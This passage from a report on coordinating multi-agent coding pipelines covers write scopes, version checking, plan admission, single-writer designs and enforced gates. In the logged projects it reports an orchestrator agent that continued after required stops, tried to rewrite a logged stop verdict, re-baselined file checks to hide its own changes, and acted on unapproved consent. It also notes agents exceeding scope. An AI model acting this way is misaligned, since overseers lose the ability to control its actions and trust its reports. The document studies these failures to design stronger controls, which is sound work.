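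UT Austin's slides on agent permissions describe separate Codex settings for what the agent can touch (`sandbox_mode`) and when it must ask for approval (`approval_policy`). Gemini CLI combines these controls in named modes. "Default", "Auto-edit" and "Yolo" require progressively fewer confirmations, and a review by a second model can be added to each.

A pipeline also needs different limits for different agents. Claude Code can give an agent its own list of tools, and in the workflow Abdo and Brom describe, the reviewer has only tools for reading. This works for a reviewer because another agent can file its verdict. But a tool list is too coarse a limit for the coder, which needs an editing tool for the source files and could use the same tool to change the tests.

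Few projects seem to record such limits where others can see them. Abdo and Brom cite a survey of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries. The survey's author treats that figure as only a rough indication, and some users may keep their limits in personal settings outside the repository.

### After the run and at the merge

Comparing files before and after an agent runs can find changes that earlier limits let through. Software lists the files at both points and reports every difference outside the agent's scope. Qu and colleagues compare a hash of each file, while Abdo and Brom's workflow compares the path, size and modification time of each file in a single folder.

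The orchestrator should also take a new snapshot at every handoff. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each comparison goes back to the start of the session, so a later task can change, unnoticed, a file that an earlier task had declared. The rate-limit pipeline would have the same problem if it compared files only once, at the end. A change to `tests/test_limiter.py` would look like the tester's work even if the coder had made it.

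Comparing files does not show what an agent has read. *SNARE* (2026), another benchmark of overeager behaviour, gives the example of an agent that opened a settings file outside its scope and copied a database address from it into the script it was writing. A comparison would show the new script, but not where the address came from.

Human monitoring is unlikely to fill these gaps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected users' reports of agents that departed from their expectations, including agents that exceeded their authority. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

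The merge is the last point at which software can apply a write scope. Each agent works in its own copy of the repository. Before anything enters the shared version, a program lists every file that the agent created, changed or deleted, whichever tool it used. The program accepts the merge only if the pipeline's permissions allow that agent to make every one of those changes. This check cannot undo an email or a change to a live database, so the pipeline needs to limit those actions through the agent's credentials.

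In another version of the MCFM translation, many agents translated files in parallel. Each wrote only its own output, and a single integrator agent added the files to the shared build and ran the checks. This keeps the parallel agents from changing one another's files, but it gives the integrator wide access, so the integrator's work needs a separate check.

With Claude Code and Opus 5 throughout, the arrangement also cost more, at $2.91 per file compared with $1.18 and $1.88 in the two runs of the simpler loop with an author and a reviewer. Dhruv and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to every parallel agent having to read the same background material before it could translate one small file.

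## Several agents writing at the same time

Two agents can stay within their write scopes and still break a program. Suppose one agent may change only `src/limiter.py` and another only `src/api.py`. The limiter contains a function, `allow(user)`, that returns true if the user may make another request. The second agent reads this function and writes code that answers a request whenever the result is true. Meanwhile, the first agent changes the function to return the number of seconds the user has to wait, with 0 for no wait. Python treats 0 as false and every other number as true, so the service now refuses users within the limit and serves those over it.

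Git, the usual tool for combining code changes, would report no conflict because the agents changed different files. The second agent's code was correct for the function it had read, but that function changed before the two pieces were merged. A write scope does not prevent this error, because it limits what an agent may change without keeping what the agent has read up to date.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a failure of this kind on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (a packaged version of a program). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic) for one of those services, `geo`. The canary had to use the same image as `geo`.

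| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | A finds three to repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image that `geo` uses | B sees the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image and is not on A's list |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | The canary keeps the bad image |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the task. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary along with the other bad services. The result is therefore not what database researchers call serialisable, meaning that doing the same work one task after another, in some order, would produce it. The canary was not yet running, so nothing would have raised an alarm until it received real traffic.

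The agents wrote to different objects throughout, so dividing the writes did not help. Two agents need no coordination only if each one's writes avoid everything that the other reads or writes:

writes(A) ∩ (reads(B) ∪ writes(B)) = ∅, and the same with A and B exchanged

That is hard to arrange, because agents often search a whole repository or list a whole cluster before they start. The methods below allow some overlap and differ in when they check for conflicts.

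| Method | When it looks for a conflict | Effect on the `allow(user)` error |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive ownership | When the orchestrator assigns files | Misses it |
| Version checking | At each write | Catches it if the second agent writes after the function has changed |
| Admission before writing | Before work starts, and when an agent needs another file | Catches it if the second agent declared that it relies on the function |
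| Automatic merging | As edits arrive | Misses it, unless the agents tell each other |

### One owner for each file

Exclusive ownership is the simplest method. The orchestrator puts each file in only one agent's write scope and assigns parts of the job that need the same file to the same agent. An agent that needs a change in another agent's file asks the owner to make it. If software enforces these scopes, agents cannot overwrite one another's work. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams use an advisory version, with instructions in the prompts to work on separate sets of files.

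Work is often hard to divide cleanly among agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, had a manager agent divide programming projects among up to four engineer agents. Of the resulting tasks, 91.4% covered a single file, but half still showed signs of depending on other work. In the first round, 21.7% of tasks overlapped with another task's files, and this rose to 35.1% with up to eight engineers. These figures are estimates based on the wording of the assignments, but they suggest that narrow tasks often depend on other work.

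A common alternative is to give each agent its own copy of the repository, called a worktree, and merge the copies at the end. The agents then cannot disturb each other while they work, but they also cannot see each other's changes, and the merge would not detect the `allow(user)` error.

### Checking versions at each write

STORM, the system that Liu and colleagues built, keeps all the agents in one shared folder and checks what they have read:

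1. Every file has a version number, which rises by one with each accepted change.
2. When an agent reads a file, software records the version it saw.
3. When the agent tries to write any file, software compares every recorded version with the current one.
4. If all of them match, the write goes through.
5. If any file has changed, software rejects the write. It returns the current text of the target file, any changes to it and a list of the other files that are out of date.
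6. The agent gets a short reservation on the target file, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work.

Suppose the second agent read version 3 of `src/limiter.py`, and the first agent has since saved version 4. The second agent's write to `src/api.py` fails, and the agent learns that the limiter has changed. It can then read the new function and correct its code before saving.

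Version checking can still miss a conflict, depending on which agent writes first. If the second agent saves `src/api.py` before the first agent changes the function, what it read is still current and the write goes through. Unless the first agent has also read a file that has since changed, its write passes too, and the program is broken. The check could miss the canary for the same reason, because B created it before A changed `geo`. It would stop A only if the list of services counted as something A had read. A pipeline that uses version checking therefore still needs a gate that tests the combined program.

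Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, where agents must write the missing code for 16 real Python projects whose tests are left in place. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with costs calculated from the published cost-efficiency figures.

| Arrangement | Mean pass rate per project | Share of all tests passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% | $66 |
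| Four engineers, told to keep to their own files | 65.4% | 24.0% | $185 |
| Four engineers, separate copies merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% | $212 |
| STORM without explanatory comments | 70.9% | 26.6% | $213 |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% | $292 |

STORM's instructions also require every engineer to put a short comment above each block of code, stating who wrote it and what it is for. Without those comments (fourth row), STORM's lead over separate copies falls from 18.7 points to 7.1 on the mean pass rate, and from 21.6 points to 2.0 on the share of all tests. Most of the gain depends on agents explaining their work to one another, which is closer to a good handoff than to a limit on writing. The comments might help less in separate copies, where other agents cannot see them until the merge, but the experiment did not test that.

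Telling the engineers to keep to their own files (second row) did no better than separate copies. Liu and colleagues report that agents often ignored the instruction and overwrote one another's work, but they did not test file ownership with enforced limits.

STORM's advantage over a single agent also depends on the model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's mean pass rates were 70.5% and 63.2%, well above those for separate copies (57.4% and 44.0%) but slightly below those for one agent (75.3% and 65.2%). With both models, STORM still passed more tests in total than one agent because it did better on some of the largest projects. With Qwen, it passed 74.2% of the tests for `babel`, compared with 3.6% for one agent.

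Results varied widely by project, and each approach did much better than the other on some. With Sonnet, a single agent passed 99.7% of the tests for `chardet` and STORM passed 22.1%, while on `imapclient` the single agent passed 9.7% and STORM 89.1%. The results appear to come from one run per project, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could move the averages by several points.

The differences were smaller on PaperBench, where agents write the code for 20 research papers and a model judges it. With Sonnet, STORM scored 74.1, separate copies 72.7 and one agent 68.7.

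On Commit0-Lite, raising the maximum number of engineers from two to eight increased the share of all tests passed from 38.2% to 69.7% and the cost from $199 to $429, while the total running time stayed at about 13 hours. However, the share of work that passed the manager's review fell from 81.2% with four engineers to 67.1% with eight.

STORM can reject only writes that go through its own editing tool. If an agent changes a file with a shell command, software detects the change only after it happens. The check also treats a file as a single unit, so an edit to one function blocks an agent that relies on a different function in the same file. Files that many agents use can therefore delay all of them.

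### Comparing plans before work starts

With version checking, an agent learns of a conflict only after it has done the work. Admission before writing compares the agents' plans first. In Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, each agent declares what it intends to change, which version of the repository it starts from and what other work it relies on. The declaration also divides the agent's possible changes into two groups:

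- **Committed scope** covers what the agent expects to change. It reserves the right to write there from the start.
- **Contingent scope** covers what the agent may turn out to need. It reserves nothing until the agent tries to write there.

An ordinary program compares the agent's committed scope with the declarations of all agents already at work. If nothing conflicts, the agent can start. Two agents may work on the same file if they declare separate regions of it, and software later checks that their edits stayed within those regions. If the plans conflict, one agent waits for the other, or the planner has to divide the work differently.

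Suppose the limiter agent commits to `src/limiter.py` and the API agent to `src/api.py`, and both list `src/settings.py` as contingent. They can start together, because neither has reserved the settings file. When the limiter agent first tries to write to it, Claim Plane does the following:

1. Software looks for a contingent entry that covers the file. If there is none, it blocks the write.
2. If the entry is broader than necessary, such as everything under `src/`, software narrows it to this one file.
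3. It drafts a new version of the agent's declaration, with the file moved to the committed scope.
4. It compares the new version with every other active declaration.
5. If there is no conflict, the new declaration takes effect and the write goes ahead. Otherwise the old declaration stays in force and software blocks the write.

Nikolaev calls this step promotion. If the API agent now tries to write to the settings file, its own promotion fails while the limiter agent's declaration is active. Without contingent scope, both agents would have had to reserve the file at the start, and one would have waited even if neither changed it.

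Claim Plane can also detect changes to what an agent has read. If the API agent declares that it relies on `allow(user)` and that function changes, Claim Plane marks the API agent's work, and any work that builds on it, as out of date. The work stays out of date until the agents revise their declarations and pass the comparison again. Claim Plane relies on agents to declare their dependencies completely, whereas STORM records their reads automatically.

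Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of features from CooperBench, three labeled "conflict" and three labeled "clean". CooperBench is a benchmark of more than 600 tasks in which coding agents work together. According to Nikolaev, it shows that agents lose a substantial part of their ability when they collaborate, including agents that are more capable on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro planned the work and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code.

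| Arrangement | Pairs passed | Pairs run in series from the start |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel, without Claim Plane | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, static scope | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, dynamic scope | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always in series | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Static scope treats every contingent item as committed. The planner had listed many files that the agents might need, so the plans always overlapped and the agents never worked in parallel. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that Claim Plane makes parallel work safe. Dynamic scope, the version with promotion, let half the pairs start in parallel. It made seven promotions and stopped two runs in which an agent tried to write somewhere it had not declared.

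Six pairs are too few to rank the arrangements. Static scope and "always in series" both ran everything one after another, yet their results differ by two pairs, the same gap as between "always in series" and parallel work. A method that passes 61% of pairs in the long run would pass six in a row about one time in twenty. The test also had only one run per pair, and the agents started with the locations of the correct changes, taken from the benchmark's solutions. Nikolaev presents the test only as a sign that the mechanism works and plans a larger one with 30 pairs and three runs of each.

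*ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar system that can compare units smaller than a file, such as regions of code. Its seven layers of checks test, among other things, whether two changes affect a shared part of the program, whether one depends on something the other writes, and whether the original code has changed since the agent read it. The last layer is an ordinary file lock, used when the other checks cannot separate the changes. The system then lets the changes proceed in parallel, combines them, puts them in order or blocks them. A separate component applies the accepted changes, so the agents that propose them never write to the shared files directly.

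ATM's main benchmark has 20 scenarios and 42 comparisons between modes of operation, and Huang also describes three real cases in which agents planned to change the same file. Huang claims only that the approach is feasible, not that it outperforms other systems. Huang supports checking early partly by citing AgenticFlict, a dataset in which 27.67% of simulated merges of AI agents' pull requests had conflicts. That figure shows how much repair work can build up before a merge, but ATM works within a single shared folder and would not prevent conflicts between separate pull requests.

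### Merging edits as they arrive

Online document editors let several people type at once and merge their changes automatically. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, apply the same technique to coding agents. It relies on a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing text so that every copy ends up identical whatever order the edits arrive in. AgentRoom works as follows:

1. The agents share a folder and can see who is working on what.
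2. Before writing a file, an agent claims it. Software refuses the claim if another agent already holds the file.
3. An agent whose claim fails chooses another file.
4. Software merges all edits character by character within two seconds.
5. The agents send one another messages about their progress and release files when they finish.

The merge preserves everyone's text, but the combined text may not work. If two agents insert different versions of the same function at the same place, both versions survive and the program may not compile. The claims are there to prevent this. If N agents each choose one of K files at random, the chance that at least two choose the same file is

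p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With two agents and five files, p is 20%, and with four agents it is 81%. Claims would reduce p to zero if every agent respected them, but they are advisory. The software refuses a second claim to the same file but doesn't stop an agent from writing without a claim. Cho and Lee chose this design because a strict lock would have prevented an agent from correcting a routing error in a teammate's file. In a pipeline with separate roles, the same freedom would let the coder change a test instead of fixing the code.

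In the main experiment, the agents had ten minutes to produce a financial ledger of at least 15 files. All the agents ran on Sonnet 4.6, and a model judge scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design and coding in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents with separate copies | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with automatic merging only | 0.575 | 11 |
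| The same with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same with claims and messages (AgentRoom) | 0.669 | 14 |

Cho and Lee conclude that coordination matters more than parallel work or automatic merging. The clearest difference is between AgentRoom and separate copies (0.213, p = 0.003). But when both agents had written the same file, the arrangement with separate copies kept the later version and discarded the other, so an ordinary Git merge would have been a stronger baseline. Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of claims and messages, and that difference of 0.081 is within the range of chance.

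AgentRoom also reduced the share of runs in which the agents gave up early and left little more than a stub. Across four tasks and three models, this happened in 40 of 131 runs with one agent and 5 of 94 with AgentRoom. Much of the reduction could come from having a second agent. If two agents each gave up 31% of the time, independently, both would give up in about 9% of runs, or 9 of 94.

AgentRoom did not benefit from more than two agents. Its mean scores for one to four agents were 0.544, 0.669, 0.553 and 0.489, whereas STORM's results improved up to eight agents. STORM has a manager that divides the work and often uses fewer engineers than it is allowed, while AgentRoom's agents divide the work among themselves through a single message channel. The tasks and scoring also differ, so the two studies do not show which of these differences explains the contrast.

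### Locks, restarts and notifications

Databases have handled simultaneous writes for decades, mainly in two ways. One locks everything a task reads or writes until the task ends. The other, optimistic control, lets tasks run freely, checks for conflicts and restarts any task that relied on outdated data. Both work well when a task takes milliseconds but are much less suitable when an agent takes minutes. Lyu and colleagues compared both with their own system, CoAgent, on the canary example.

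| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

With locks, the agents deadlocked. Both began by reading widely, which locked much of the cluster against changes. A could not repair `geo` because B had read it, and B could not create the canary because A had read the list of services. Software ended the deadlock by cancelling B's work, and B had to wait for A to finish before starting again. The restart method discarded about 32 seconds of B's work, although only one setting in it was wrong.

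CoAgent leaves it to the agent to repair only what the conflict affected:

1. Before the agents start, software puts them in a fixed order, here A before B.
2. The agents work at the same time. Every tool declares what it reads and writes, and each reversible write comes with a way to undo it.
3. When an agent reads something, it sees the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order, but not those made by later ones.
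4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, software notifies the later agent. The agent decides whether the change matters and corrects whatever depended on the old value.
5. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's write to the same object, software undoes the later write where necessary and applies both in the right order.
6. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

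In the canary example, B received a notification when A repaired `geo`. B then reread the image and corrected the canary with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's write.

The fixed order prevents the agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y while the other sets y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, every correction triggers another. In CoAgent, only the agent later in the order receives notifications, so it corrects its value once and stops.

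The full test used ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from managing clusters, and ran each pair ten times per method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per run and were just 1.04 times as fast as working in series. Restarting was 0.93 times as fast as working in series and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in series and used 1.15 times as many tokens, but it was correct about 5% less often. In those failures, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

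Lyu and colleagues designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the 13% does not show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. The built-in conflicts also put restarting at a disadvantage, since it wastes no work when tasks don't conflict. But according to Liu and colleagues, a January 2026 blog post by Cursor, a coding-tool company, reported that optimistic control worked better than locks for long-running coding agents, though it still needed a hierarchy to divide up the tasks. Optimistic control probably helps more when the work is already divided well enough to make conflicts rare.

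CoAgent's guarantee holds only if every action goes through a tool that declares its effects, and an unrestricted shell doesn't declare them. A separate agent with read-only access to the cluster therefore builds suitable tools on request. It started with no tools and built 25 over 71 cluster-management tasks. The agent using them completed 63 of the tasks, while an agent with a shell completed 45. The test did not involve agents working at the same time, but it suggests that restricting agents to such tools need not make them less capable.

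### Letting only one agent write

The simplest way to avoid conflicts between writers is to have only one. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is the best-known advocate of this approach. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argues for it from two principles: agents should share their context, and actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that writes code makes many small decisions without stating them, such as how to name things or what to do with an empty input. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) explains that parallel agents cannot see one another's decisions, so their interfaces and styles clash and they duplicate code.

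Suppose one agent stores waiting times in seconds and another, in a new file, assumes milliseconds. If neither has read the other's work, no recorded version is out of date and no declared dependency has changed, so all of the methods above could let both files through. A single writer would probably have used one unit, because its first choice would still have been in its context when it wrote the second file.

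Ten months later, Yan wrote in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that a lot had changed. Cognition now says that a narrower class of multi-agent system works, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that writes happen in one sequence. For example, according to ZenML's summary of the post, *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a reviewer can send comments to the agent that writes the code, and a small, fast model can consult a larger one on difficult questions.

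This is one company's account of its own product, but some of the measurements support it. In the AgentRoom experiment, two agents with separate copies did worse than one agent. On Commit0-Lite, a single agent had a higher mean pass rate than STORM with two of the three models, and with Sonnet the single agent cost less than a quarter as much. STORM's result with Sonnet is the strongest evidence against the company's account, especially on large projects, where one agent may run out of steps before it finishes. Writing in sequence does not guarantee good work either. The three-phase sequence scored lowest in the AgentRoom experiment, and four of its six runs ended with little more than a stub.

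Speed is the main reason to allow several writers, and a simple calculation shows how many failures it can justify. Let s be how many times faster the agents finish when they work in parallel, and q the share of parallel runs that fail. If the pipeline notices every failure and repeats the job in series, the average time, as a multiple of the time in series, is

1/s + q

Parallel work therefore saves time only if q is less than 1 − 1/s. In the CoAgent tests, uncoordinated agents were about 1.5 times as fast and failed 87% of the time. They would take about 1.5 times as long as agents working in series (0.67 + 0.87 = 1.54). With CoAgent, the agents would take about a quarter less time than working in series (0.71 + 0.05 = 0.76). The calculation assumes that failures are visible and that repeating the work can undo them, but the canary failure was not visible.

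Agents that write one at a time can still have separate write scopes. In the rate-limit pipeline, the coder can finish the source files before the tester starts on the tests. The tester then reads code that is no longer changing, and the coder still cannot edit the tests its code must pass.

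## Both controls at work in logged projects

Abdo and Brom built a workflow for Claude Code that combines gates with write scopes, and they logged nine jobs they ran with it. A person approves the work stage by stage, a reviewer agent with read-only tools checks each document, and each task lists the files it may change. After every block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the files in the project folder with an earlier inventory. Claude Code enforces the reviewer's tool list, but nearly all the other controls are advisory because they are instructions to the model whose work they limit.

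### One task from specification to archive

The rate limiter would pass through the workflow like this:

1. **Decision.** The main agent interviews the user, one question per message. It records the decision, here a limit of 100 requests per minute, and the alternatives that the user rejected.
2. **Specification.** The agent writes the specification and supports every technical claim with a source that it has opened.
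3. **Plan.** It reads the project folder and lists the files to change, the side effects and a way to verify each step.
4. **Tasks.** It splits the plan into tasks for an agent that will have seen nothing else. One task might permit changes to `src/limiter.py` only. Tasks that share no files and do not depend on one another can form a block.
5. **Execution.** The main agent, now acting as orchestrator, gives each task to a new executor agent with a fixed paragraph that limits it to the listed files. If the executor sees a fault elsewhere, it reports the fault and leaves it alone.
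6. **Archive.** The agent files the documents away and proposes lessons for the project's memory, which the user accepts or refuses.

At each stage, the reviewer checks the new document against the one it came from and a fixed list of defects, so it could catch a specification that has "per second" where the recorded decision has "per minute". It grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The main agent fixes the blocking findings and passes the rest to the user. The user must state their approval of each of the first four documents before the next stage starts.

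A new round of execution begins whenever work starts or resumes. The orchestrator records file sizes and dates at the start of each round and again after each block. If it finds a changed file that no completed task listed, it should stop the round and may not undo the change on its own.

### What the inventory checks found

| Job | Tasks done | Inventory checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier for a research article | 27 of 27 | 17 | Completed |
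| Evidence check for the same article | 28 of 29 | 29 | Interrupted |
| Technical book revision | 42 of 152 | 45 | Interrupted |
| Numerical solver in Fortran | 20 of 20 | 24 | Completed |
| Test of a trading strategy | 20 of 20 | 13 | Completed |
| Technical book revision, another project | 21 of 202 | 12 | In progress |
| Video-analysis software | 42 of 42 | 29 | Completed |
| Second feature of the same software | 49 of 50 | 45 | In progress |
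| Abdo and Brom's own paper | 39 of 39 | 33 | Completed |

The nine jobs came from seven projects, and the agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks. The two book revisions account for 291 of the 293 unfinished tasks, so the overall figure is not a success rate. In the other seven jobs, the agents finished 225 of 227 tasks. The records also let the agents resume interrupted work. One book revision ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, and later sessions continued from the ticked tasks and the log.

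The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of the 247 checks, and four of those checks stopped a round.

| Origin of the change | Flagged checks | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| File-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| The authors' own requests or authorisation | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command | 1 | 0 |
| An executor's own action | 1 | 1 |

The sync software left temporary files, changed the dates of two scripts and replaced a build file with an older version. The verification command rebuilt files that its task should have listed. The executor ran an unrequested syntax check that left cache files behind.

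Executors therefore kept closely to their file lists, and nearly all the alarms had other causes. The alarms about sync software gave the orchestrator practice in explaining changes away.

No job ran without the lists, so we cannot tell from the logs how much they helped. Experiments by Qu and colleagues suggest that a written scope does reduce overstepping, but these executors might have stayed within scope anyway. An inventory of files also misses some kinds of overstepping. In one job, an executor refactored code that nobody had asked it to change, which an inventory cannot catch if the task permits changes to that file. Executors also wrote scratch files and downloads outside the project folder, and the only record of these is in their own reports.

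### An orchestrator that judged its own checks

The count of 11 comes from the orchestrator's own verdicts. When Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries, they found more undeclared changes in entries the orchestrator had marked as clean. For example, the orchestrator had rerun parts of the video-analysis software outside any task. On at least three occasions, it took a new starting inventory after such changes, so later checks did not flag them. Abdo and Brom give no corrected total, because that would require judging whether a change the user authorised counts as undeclared. Nobody can repeat the checks, since the orchestrator saved inventories only for whole rounds.

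The orchestrator also decided what to do about a flagged change. In four of the 11 cases it carried on, although the rule required it to stop. In two others, the round stopped because a task had failed its own verification. In another, the orchestrator deleted the sync software's files without asking, and then the round paused for the authors.

The clearest failure came during the first book revision. The orchestrator found an undeclared change and logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. The orchestrator still checked the next block four minutes later, without a message from the authors in the meantime.

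The change was harmless because the authors had ordered it, and most of the others were harmless too. But the same model compared the files, interpreted the rule and wrote the log, so a later reader cannot tell a clean block from one that the orchestrator excused.

The study has a similar weakness. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and are the subjects of the study. Claude Code wrote the logs and also analysed them under Abdo and Brom's direction, and no second person checked how it had classified the changes. The reported failures are more credible than the reported successes, because they count against the pair's own design and some also appear in transcripts or file histories.

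### The reviewer's record

The reviewer's 111 surviving reports, from four projects, cover 20 documents and contain 75 blocking findings. The reviewer made 72 of these findings before execution began, when a correction meant changing only a document. It found a blocking problem in its first review of 15 of the 20 documents, including every specification and task list. Common faults were technical claims without evidence, success criteria that depended on opinion, and verification steps that nobody could run as written.

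Only five reports were clean, although the reviewer was told that it should usually find nothing. The documents may have been worse than its instructions implied, or the reviewer may have reported faults too readily. Abdo and Brom had no independent list of the real defects, so the reviewer's detection rate and false-rejection rate are unknown.

The orchestrator was supposed to send the reviewer only the document's path and stage. In 39 of the 81 prompts that the transcripts preserve, it added text of its own, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. A reviewer should not receive such accounts, for the reasons given with the reviewer experiments above.

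The orchestrator also called the reviewer far more often than the workflow specified. In the three projects with transcripts, 51 of 82 calls were repeat reviews, and they used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of these repeats followed a report with no blocking findings, yet six of the thirty found a blocking fault in the revised document. A strict limit of one review would have saved most of the tokens but missed those six findings. The documents had changed between reviews, so it is unclear how many of the faults were new.

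### Consent that nobody gave

In the first book revision, the orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list the authors had already approved.

The reviewer warned that the new tasks lacked the authors' approval and that one of them left a decision to the executor. It rated this finding serious, so under the workflow's rules the orchestrator should have passed it to the authors. Instead, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors within two minutes, without another review. When the authors saw the new figures, they objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old ones.

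The inventory check flagged the restoration, but the orchestrator had not flagged the replacement. This is probably because the four new tasks listed the files they would change, while the restoration took place outside any task. An inventory check relies on the task list, so it cannot detect an unauthorised change once an agent has added that change to the list. An approval tied to an exact version of the list would have lapsed when the orchestrator added the tasks.

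Abdo and Brom suggest that software should run the inventory checks, impose the stops, write the reviewer's prompts and require approval for new tasks. They also suggest comparing files by content instead of date, and giving users a formal way to request a change during a round. They tested none of these changes, but other projects have built some of them.

### Checks that a program starts

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a program moves the work from specification to plan, tasks and code. Before each stage, a read-only step searches the project for relevant files and conventions. After each stage, a validation step looks for faults such as references to nonexistent files, and once the code is ready it runs the project's tests. A model still makes many of these judgements, but it does not decide whether a check runs.

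The checks were tested on 32 features in five open-source projects. Each feature went through four versions of the pipeline, for 128 runs in total. MiniMax-M2.5 did the work, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored it from 1 to 5. The timing figures come from 15 or 16 pairs of completed runs.

| Version | Quality score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code, with checks | 3.50 | 15.5 |
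| Specification, plan and tasks first | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Specification, plan and tasks first, with checks | 3.66 | 37.2 |

The checks raised the staged version's score by 0.15, a small but statistically significant gain, and made it take 55% longer. Without the checks, writing the three documents before the code scored barely higher than going straight to code. Validation alone raised the staged version's score to 3.57, and the preliminary search alone raised it to 3.53.

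People did not confirm the model's preference. In a blinded comparison of the two staged versions on six features, they cast 19 votes for the version without checks, 8 for the version with them, and 33 for a tie. Six features are too few to show that the checks made the work worse, but the votes weaken the case that the checks improved it. Nearly all of the projects' existing tests passed in every version, so they do not show which version was better.

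In a separate test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the checks raised the share solved from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five more issues. The staged runs approved every plan automatically, so the study provides no evidence about human gates. It compares having these checks with not having them, so it doesn't show whether checks started by software work better than checks started by a model.

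### Controls outside the agents' reach

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework in which a program chooses each step and a person approves every gate. Agents may not weaken or delete the approved tests while they write the code. The program records success only when the tests pass on a temporary copy of a real database, whatever the agent reports.

Consort allows legitimate changes. If a later requirement replaces an earlier one, a designated step may rewrite only the affected tests, and the program then reruns them. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no such procedure, which is partly why their own requests appeared as undeclared changes.

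*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar controls to agents that wrote code and ran experiments on language model design. Each piece of work had its own GitHub issue, and a guard rejected any change to a path outside that issue's scope. A second program, the checker, compared the settings recorded by each run with the approved study plan rather than relying on the agents' reports.

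The researchers kept four decisions for themselves:

- approving new work or a change to approved work
- merging a change into the shared code
- exceeding a study's computing budget
- concluding a study

They could delegate a merge to an agent only if the latest review had passed that exact version and the merge did not change certain protected files, including the data, the evaluation code and the rules themselves.

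The two designs would have dealt with several of the failures in Abdo and Brom's logs as follows.

| Failure in the logs | Consort | LoopTitan |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator continued after a stop | A program controls the next step | The guard rejects changes outside the issue's paths, but an agent has to stop a faulty experiment |
| The orchestrator added tasks after approval | The specification and test list stay frozen until a person approves a new plan | Researchers must approve any change to approved work |
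| The orchestrator's account reached the reviewer | Agents in different roles share no memory | The reviewer starts a fresh session and receives only the change |
| The orchestrator tried to rewrite a verdict | The test program's result decides what counts as success | Nobody can change a run's recorded settings afterwards |

LoopTitan's checker only reports problems. If a run breaks the study plan, an agent has to notice the report and stop the run, so part of the old weakness remains. But here the agent did not write the evidence, and a researcher can run the same check again.

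The project's record covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or were stopped. In one study of eight runs, the checker found no deviation from the plan. The record shows that a research group can work under such controls for several weeks. But Tian and colleagues do not say how many changes the guard rejected, and they did not run the project without it, so the record does not measure the guard's effect.

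Hartman reports no outcomes for Consort either. The paper compares Consort's features with those of four other frameworks, but Hartman built Consort and chose which features to compare. The claim that enforced controls produce better software is a hypothesis for a planned experiment, in which the same model would build the same software features under each framework. The experiment would count the defects that pass a framework's own gates but fail a separate set of tests, and the tests that agents weakened or deleted.

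Of these projects, only Dhruv and colleagues' translation of MCFM compared enforced limits with the same kind of limits in a prompt. As described earlier, the enforced version stayed within its limits and cost less per file, but it translated about as many files as the prompt version.

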